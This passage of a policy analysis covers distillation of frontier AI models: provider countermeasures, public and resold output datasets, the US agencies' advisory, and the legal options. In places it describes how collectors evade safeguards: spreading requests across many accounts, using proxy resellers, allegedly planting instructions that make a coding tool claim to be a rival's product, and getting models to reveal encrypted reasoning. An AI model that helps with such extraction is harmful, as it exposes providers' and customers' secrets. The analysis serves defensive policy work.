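Rate limits have a similar weakness. On 6 October, OpenAI reduced its API usage tiers, which set monthly limits, from five to three. A customer moves up automatically after buying enough credit, so a collector can raise its own limit. It can also spread its requests over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came from about 24,000 accounts, an average of roughly 670 each. A per-account limit low enough to prevent collection on that scale would also restrict many ordinary customers.

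Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against ease of use. The companies would probably lose little revenue directly by turning away collectors. At the $10 per million tokens and 5,000 tokens per exchange assumed earlier, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would have brought in about $7.6 million, and less if any payments were fraudulent. Excluding all Chinese companies, or losing business customers tired of identity checks and errors, could cost far more.

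### Withheld token probabilities

OpenAI has also reduced the information in each output. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, doesn't return log-probabilities, which OpenAI offered with earlier models. This makes an archive of its outputs less useful for classic distillation.

OpenAI gives no reason for the change, and it may have had technical ones. Honest developers also lose the probabilities, which they can use to estimate how confident a model is or to choose between possible answers. Any probabilities that customers saved from earlier models are still available for training.

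### What each measure can reach

The table sorts the measures by what they can affect. Some can affect encrypted blocks that a collector stored long ago, as long as nobody can decrypt them without the provider's server.

| Measure | Future collection | Encrypted blocks already stored | Readable text already stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying reasoning to a conversation, model or account | Makes new blocks harder to exploit | Only if the API can check where they came from | No effect |
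| Ignoring blocks from banned accounts | Makes a banned account's blocks less useful | Only if the API can identify the account | No effect |
| Refusals, classifiers and output checks | Block attempts to extract reasoning | Block attempts to have them read | No effect |
| Charges for blocked requests | Raise the cost of failed attempts | Raise the cost of failed attempts | No effect |
| Account bans | Interrupt collection | Force the collector to find another account | No effect |
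| Identity checks and regional limits | Make access harder to obtain | Make access harder to obtain | No effect |
| Rate limits | Slow it down | Slow down reading in bulk | No effect |
| Withheld token probabilities | Remove them from new outputs | No effect | No effect |

To protect stored blocks, providers have to secure every model that can read them, since one weak model would be enough to expose them.

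API changes can't affect readable text that a collector already has. Anthropic attributed about 190 million exchanges between March and July to five Chinese developers, who still have whatever they saved. Anyone who kept full reasoning traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet still has those too. For such text, a provider has to rely on contracts and the law, helped by any watermark it added before sending the text.

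### Why slowing collection still helps

Slowing collection could matter because an advantage over other developers may last only months. If outputs stayed valuable for decades, slowing collection would achieve little, because a collector could take longer. If a collector could previously gather the data it needed in one month, cutting its collection rate by 90 per cent would extend this to ten months, and cutting it by 99 per cent would extend it to more than eight years.

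Open-weight models catch up after about four months on average, according to Epoch AI. By then, the collector would have 40 per cent of its data with the smaller reduction and 4 per cent with the larger, and could use the open-weight model to produce the rest. A provider that can slow collection this much can protect most of its lead without stopping collection completely, unless the first few per cent of the data provide most of the benefit.

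This reasoning doesn't apply to customers' secrets, some of which stay sensitive for decades. Slowing attempts to read blocks that contain them only postpones the harm. Tying blocks to accounts protects these customers better, and so would retiring old keys and deleting every copy.

Collectors can also go to another provider, as Zhipu did for part of its work when Fable's safeguards got in the way. Anthropic's figure could therefore be accurate even if the total reasoning extracted from all providers fell much less. A collector that switches may have to accept a weaker teacher model, but several companies now offer models of similar ability.

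OpenAI recommends that other developers check both answers and messages to tools for leaked reasoning, and rerun previously successful attacks whenever they update their safeguards. It also wants companies to agree on when to ban accounts. If they do, collectors will have fewer companies to collect outputs from, but a customer banned by one company by mistake may find it harder to get access from the others.

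## Published and resold collections of outputs, and what contracts and law can reach

Many people who hold a frontier model's outputs never sent the provider a request. Customers publish their conversations, researchers assemble them into datasets, and resellers keep or sell the exchanges that pass through their servers. Limits on API access don't affect these holders, so a provider that wants to stop them from training on the text has to use contracts or the law.

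### Public datasets

Researchers began publishing large collections of outputs within months of ChatGPT's release. The table shows four of the best known.

| Collection | Size | Model that wrote the outputs | Licence on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 instructions with answers | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | Non-commercial use only |
| ShareGPT (2023) | About 70,000 conversations in the copy used to train Vicuna | ChatGPT | Unofficial copies, no agreed licence |
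| WildChat-4.8M (2025) | 3.2 million conversations in the public version | Several OpenAI models | Any use, with credit to the source |
| OpenThoughts3 (2025) | 1.2 million reasoning traces | QwQ-32B, an open-weight model | Any use, under Apache 2.0 |

Stanford researchers paid OpenAI to generate the Alpaca examples. People posted their ChatGPT conversations on the website ShareGPT, and the developers of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, gathered them as training data. The Allen Institute for AI collected WildChat by giving people free use of OpenAI's models if they agreed to let it publish their conversations. The OpenThoughts team ran QwQ-32B on selected problems and saved its reasoning.

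Of the four, only OpenThoughts3 raises no conflict with the teacher's provider, because the licence for its teacher, QwQ-32B, doesn't restrict training on the model's outputs. OpenAI restricts what its customers do with outputs, but WildChat's licence lets anyone use the conversations for any purpose. Alpaca rules out commercial use, which passes on part of OpenAI's restriction.

ShareGPT's conversations are more than three years old, and few developers would train a chatbot on them now because the answers are too weak. Engineers still use the file to test how fast a server handles realistic requests, since the prompts came from real people and the quality of the answers doesn't affect the test.

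Public code repositories contain session logs from AI agents, a newer kind of archive. Panfilov and colleagues found 6,708 such logs that contained encrypted reasoning blocks, some with personal data inside. Unlike chat transcripts, these logs record commands, test results and corrections as well as answers.

### Private collections and resellers

Companies and universities also build collections of outputs for their own use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this practice appeals to teams short of computing power because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query. An American model answers a hard question once, and the team can train on the saved answer as often as it likes.

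In one case from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on plans for teams of AI agents written by GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. They may have collected the plans long before they published, but either way, a model well behind the frontier was good enough to train a small model for a narrow task.

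Resellers hold a different kind of collection. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of proxy services, known as "transfer stations", that people in China use to reach American models despite the providers' regional restrictions. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), these services charge a fraction of the official price and help customers get round Chinese access controls as well as American ones. Other intermediaries combine many models behind one API and automatically hide the details that would identify the user.

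A transfer station passes on each request and answer, so it can keep a readable copy of both. The prompts come from real users with real problems, so they may stay useful longer than the answers. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of running a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such copies. It has also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors.

Buying other people's conversations is harder to stop than collecting outputs directly, as Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. A provider can look for accounts that send thousands of similar prompts. But a transcript for sale may have begun as an ordinary customer's request, and the sale happens later, where the provider can't see it.

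### The joint advisory of September 2026

The US government's most detailed account of distillation is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) and lists the American models each one used. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but object to its covert use on an industrial scale, in breach of the providers' terms.

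The agencies accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o. MiniMax allegedly inserted instructions meant to make Anthropic's coding tool treat itself as a MiniMax product. According to SecureWorld, StepFun spread its sessions evenly over a pool of employees' accounts so that none stood out.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' AI work, not a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale, like the spending CNAS cites, doesn't show how much of the companies' progress came from the outputs. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, but SecureWorld notes that they offer no independent estimate.

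Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. All four Claude models on that list came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which could account for several entries, but Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September 2025, after that period ended. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to download and build on. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own disclosures still support the main accusation, but these problems are a reason not to rely on any single entry in the lists.

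The agencies also write that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld notes that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction, so this is an inference about what officials knew, not a claim that they ordered the campaigns.

The advisory recommends that American AI companies watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately hit their maximum usage, and subtly alter the responses they send to suspected distillers. It also recommends that they share what they find with other providers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each of them.

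The second recommendation goes further than most providers have publicly gone. A provider could reduce the depth of the reasoning, choose a different correct line of reasoning or vary the style, all without telling the customer, who could otherwise switch accounts. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. SecureWorld points out that a large business customer or somebody running a benchmark can look much like a distiller. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that alteration does little unless it reaches most of a student model's training data, so a provider that avoids altering responses to nearly all its honest customers might alter too few to do a distiller much harm.

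Antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing information, because competitors may break it if they coordinate on whom to serve. The advisory doesn't specify who would organise the exchange or how the law would protect participating companies.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral and common technique, accused Washington of double standards and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies on this pretext.

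The ministry had made a fuller case in July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, contains two arguments worth weighing. One is that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for distillation to explain them. This somewhat weakens the claim that a new model copies the latest American one, but the new model's developers could have trained on outputs from the previous generation.

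The ministry also argues that many American companies distil Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, has done so, using data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China. CSET's translators observe that the ministry rejects the idea that Chinese companies distilled American models while also arguing that everybody does it.

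Some researchers outside China also doubted the claim about Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted the model's technical innovations. They raised these doubts in July, before Anthropic, OpenAI and the US agencies published their more detailed accusations.

The two governments came slightly closer in private. At talks in Chengdu that month, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, an American official told Reuters, though they made no concrete commitments. The practical effect of that offer depends on whether the law treats distillation as theft.

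### One answer and its successive holders

Suppose a programmer pays for API access, asks a model to fix a bug and posts the session on GitHub. A researcher copies it into a dataset. Two years later, a company that has never had an account with the provider downloads the dataset and trains a coding model on it.

The programmer has a contract with the provider. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, as AsiaOne reports. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API had a comparable rule. But the programmer has only published a repair, not trained a competing model.

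In their 2025 terms, OpenAI and Anthropic assigned to the customer whatever rights they had in the outputs, "if any", while Google said it would not claim ownership of generated content. None of the three set a general limit on how long customers could keep ordinary answers, but Google did limit storage of answers that drew on its web search. Customers could store the text of those answers for 30 days to test how it was displayed, or for six months in a user's chat history.

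The researcher who copies the session may well have an account with the same provider, but that account's contract probably doesn't cover the session. OpenAI's 2025 terms defined output as what its service returns in response to the customer's own input, and the answer in this session was a response to the programmer's input that reached the dataset through GitHub.

A contract binds the people who accept it, but the company at the end of the chain found the text on a public website and never accepted the provider's terms. If the company had paid the programmer to collect answers in breach of those terms, the provider could accuse it of interfering with the contract. That accusation would be much harder to make against a company that only downloaded a public file two years later.

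The dataset's creator could attach a licence that includes the provider's restriction, as the Alpaca team partly did. But a licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise infringe a right. If nobody has a copyright in the answers, someone who ignores the licence may not infringe any right, except perhaps copyright in the prompts, which people wrote.

Transfer stations break the chain at an earlier point. The operator accepted the provider's terms, possibly under a false name, but the people who buy access from it may never have seen them. A provider could require approved resellers to include the same terms in their customers' contracts and to let the provider enforce them. OpenAI's new rule that companies need its approval to resell direct access makes this easier, but a transfer station that never asks for approval will ignore it.

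### Copyright, trade secrets and computer access

To act against someone its contracts don't bind, a provider needs a right that binds everyone. Sokhansanj (2026) reviews the possible rights under American law in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal analysis for LawAI, and finds most of them a poor fit.

Copyright protects a provider's software, but distillation doesn't copy that software. The provider also has no copyright to enforce in the answers, because text that an AI system writes without enough human authorship isn't protected. Patents don't help either, because training on an answer doesn't by itself copy a patented method, and the leading companies haven't claimed that it does.

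Trade secret law covers only secrets that their owner has made reasonable efforts to protect, and anyone with an account can get an ordinary answer from a model. The best precedent for a provider is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which a federal appeals court allowed a claim over the mass collection of insurance quotes. Each quote was public, but the defendants had allegedly taken enough of them to reproduce a valuable part of the database. Sokhansanj thinks this case marks the outer limit of the law. It concerned a proprietary database and copied software code, whereas a distiller asks a model to write new text.

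Sokhansanj adds that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. That evidence now exists, because Moonshot and the operators of the accounts OpenAI banned got models to write out reasoning that the providers had encrypted. Such reasoning is much closer to an ordinary secret than a chatbot's answer is.

To bring a claim over that reasoning, the provider would still have to show that it had taken reasonable care, and a defendant could cite Anthropic's reply to Green in May that it saw no security implications in reusing blocks. The claim couldn't cover material that providers openly supplied, such as the full thinking that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned or the token probabilities that OpenAI offered.

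Where it applies, though, trade secret law can reach somebody who never dealt with the provider. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can be liable for acquiring a secret that they know, or have reason to know, was obtained improperly. A company that buys recovered reasoning from a data vendor therefore runs a risk that it wouldn't run with ordinary answers. But if the same reasoning has circulated on public websites for two years, the provider may struggle to show that any of it is still secret.

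The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, gives a provider its most promising claim against the original collector, but breaking a website's terms isn't normally enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the law applies when people enter parts of a system that are closed to them, and that their purpose in using the open parts doesn't matter. A customer who trains a rival model on answers from a valid account has misused the answers, but probably hasn't entered a closed part of the system.

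Sokhansanj argues that a collector whom the provider has shut out could break the law by returning through false accounts, misrepresented credentials or proxies, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to take records from a public website. By that standard, Alibaba's alleged switch to another pool of accounts after a ban looks more open to legal challenge than its first collection.

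This law covers how somebody got into a computer, but it doesn't cover files already copied from it. A company that downloads a dataset from a public site hasn't accessed the provider's systems. The provider also has only two years to bring a civil claim, counted from the act or from discovering the damage, and it may not learn of a private sale of transcripts until after that period has begun.

An American court may therefore punish the use of false accounts and, in some cases, the extraction of hidden reasoning, but leave the ordinary answers in circulation. If Chinese officials act only against what counts as intellectual-property theft, their offer in Chengdu covers very little of the collecting that American companies complain about.

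### Sanctions and new statutes

The US government has so far relied mostly on warnings. In an April 2026 memorandum, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" distillation. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the government planned to tell American companies about foreign attempts, help them coordinate and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios also doubted whether distilled models would keep their abilities over time. The State Department then sent a worldwide cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

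Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that this plan would worry Chinese laboratories. Events since then mostly support this doubt, since the largest campaigns Anthropic has disclosed took place between May and July. On 16 November the government announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. These limits could make it harder to train on collected outputs, particularly for a developer that needs long reinforcement learning to get the full benefit from them, but they don't prevent the collection itself.

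In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that Sokhansanj calls the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would use sanctions, and it was still a proposal when Sokhansanj wrote in July. Existing laws on economic espionage and trade secrets provide criminal penalties and sanctions, but only for conduct that meets their definitions.

With sanctions, unlike a lawsuit, the government needn't show how a company obtained each answer or which contract it broke, so it could penalise a developer that bought every transcript from a vendor. But it would still have to show that the developer used them, and no outsider has been able to test the attributions published so far. Sanctions also come after the model has been trained and can't remove what it has learned. If the developer has published the weights, other people will already have copies.

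Sokhansanj considers sanctions more useful as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation. Sokhansanj warns most strongly against defining distillation itself as trade secret theft, even in a law aimed at China. Private companies could then use that definition to sue American competitors and researchers, which would in effect give AI developers a property right in text they didn't write. Those developers trained their own models on other people's writing and benefited from open software and published research.

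Sokhansanj's alternative is to act against fraudulent access. Congress or the antitrust authorities could let AI companies exchange information about suspicious accounts, perhaps by extending an exemption for cybersecurity information that was due to run until 30 September 2026. The government could help companies build cases under the hacking law. CAISI, a federal centre for AI standards, could study how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, since stronger measures would need that evidence.

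Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, sees more harm in waiting. The US armed forces build many of their systems on commercial models, so a rival that copies those models also narrows a military gap. Elbaum thinks it "highly likely" that distillation accounts for a significant part of China's progress, because China has only about 15 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, against roughly three-quarters for the United States. This evidence is indirect, because a shortage of chips explains why Chinese developers would want outputs but does not show how much they gained from them.

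Elbaum proposes giving the military exclusive use of some new models for a period before public release, rather than imposing sanctions or creating a new property right. The military would compensate the developers for lost sales. A recent executive order already creates a voluntary arrangement for federal access up to 30 days before release. Elbaum wants a longer head start, so that the military has put a model to use before anyone else can query it.

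Of these proposals, only this one would keep outputs out of archives, because nobody can store an answer that a model hasn't yet given to the public. But the protection ends on the day of release, and until then ordinary customers can't use the model either. Elbaum accepts that a rival could begin distilling within days of release, but expects the United States to be launching its next model by the time the rival has copied and deployed the previous one.

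Neither approach covers text that somebody has already saved. Sokhansanj's concerns how people gain access to a model, and Elbaum's concerns when they gain it, so the dataset in the programmer's example would remain legal to download under both.

### A clause requiring deletion

A provider could try to control stored text by adding a term that requires customers to delete outputs after a fixed period, such as twelve months. Google already places limits of this kind on answers drawn from web search, but those are a narrow kind of output that includes material from other people's websites.

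The clause would bind the programmer in the earlier example, but not the researcher or the company. If the programmer deleted the session from GitHub after a year, the copy in the dataset would remain. Collectors with false accounts already break the rules on training and location, so they have no reason to obey this clause either.

Twelve months is also too long to protect a provider's lead. Open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about four months on average, so by the deadline a collector could replace most of the archive with outputs from open-weight models. A three-month limit might come early enough, but the collector could train a model on the whole archive in the first week, then delete the archive as the contract required and keep the trained model.

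A breach of the deletion clause would be hard to detect, because the provider can't inspect its customers' disks and auditing more than a handful of customers would be impractical. Watermarks don't solve this, because they don't show when an output was used for training. Suppose the provider changed its secret key every month, sent an output in January 2027 and found that month's signature in a model released in June 2028. That would suggest that somebody had trained on the output, but not that they had done so after the deletion deadline in January 2028. The developer could have used it to train an earlier model in 2027 and built the new one from that. If the terms already forbid training a competing model, the signature is evidence of that breach whatever the date, and the deletion clause adds nothing.

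A deletion rule would mainly burden the customers who comply. The programmer's repair may run in a product for ten years, and deleting it would bring the fault back. In a firm where 2,000 employees each save 20 documents a week containing some AI-written text, about two million documents a year would need a deletion date, and many would mix the model's sentences with the employees' own. It would also be odd for a provider to assign its rights in an answer to the customer and then order the customer to destroy the answer.

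Some customers have to keep records by law. American securities brokers must preserve business communications for at least three years, and any company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence. Courts can also override deletion rules. In May 2025 the judge in the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. Customers who use agents have another reason to keep sessions: they may discover months later that an agent made a damaging change and need to find out how.

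The provider could exempt finished work, legal records and audit logs, but those exemptions would cover most of what customers keep. A collector could describe its archive as an audit log, and the provider would have to see the files to disprove the claim.

A deletion rule makes more sense for resellers. A company that only passes requests along needs some records for billing and for investigating abuse, but has little reason to keep the full text of conversations for a year. There are far fewer approved resellers than customers, so a provider could realistically audit them. It could also pose as a customer, send invented conversations through a reseller, and watch for them in datasets offered for sale. The rule would protect the reseller's customers, whose prompts may contain trade secrets, as much as the provider. It would not reach transfer stations, which the provider can only try to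 find and cut off.

For encrypted reasoning blocks, the provider needs no clause, because it can retire and destroy the keys whether or not customers delete anything.
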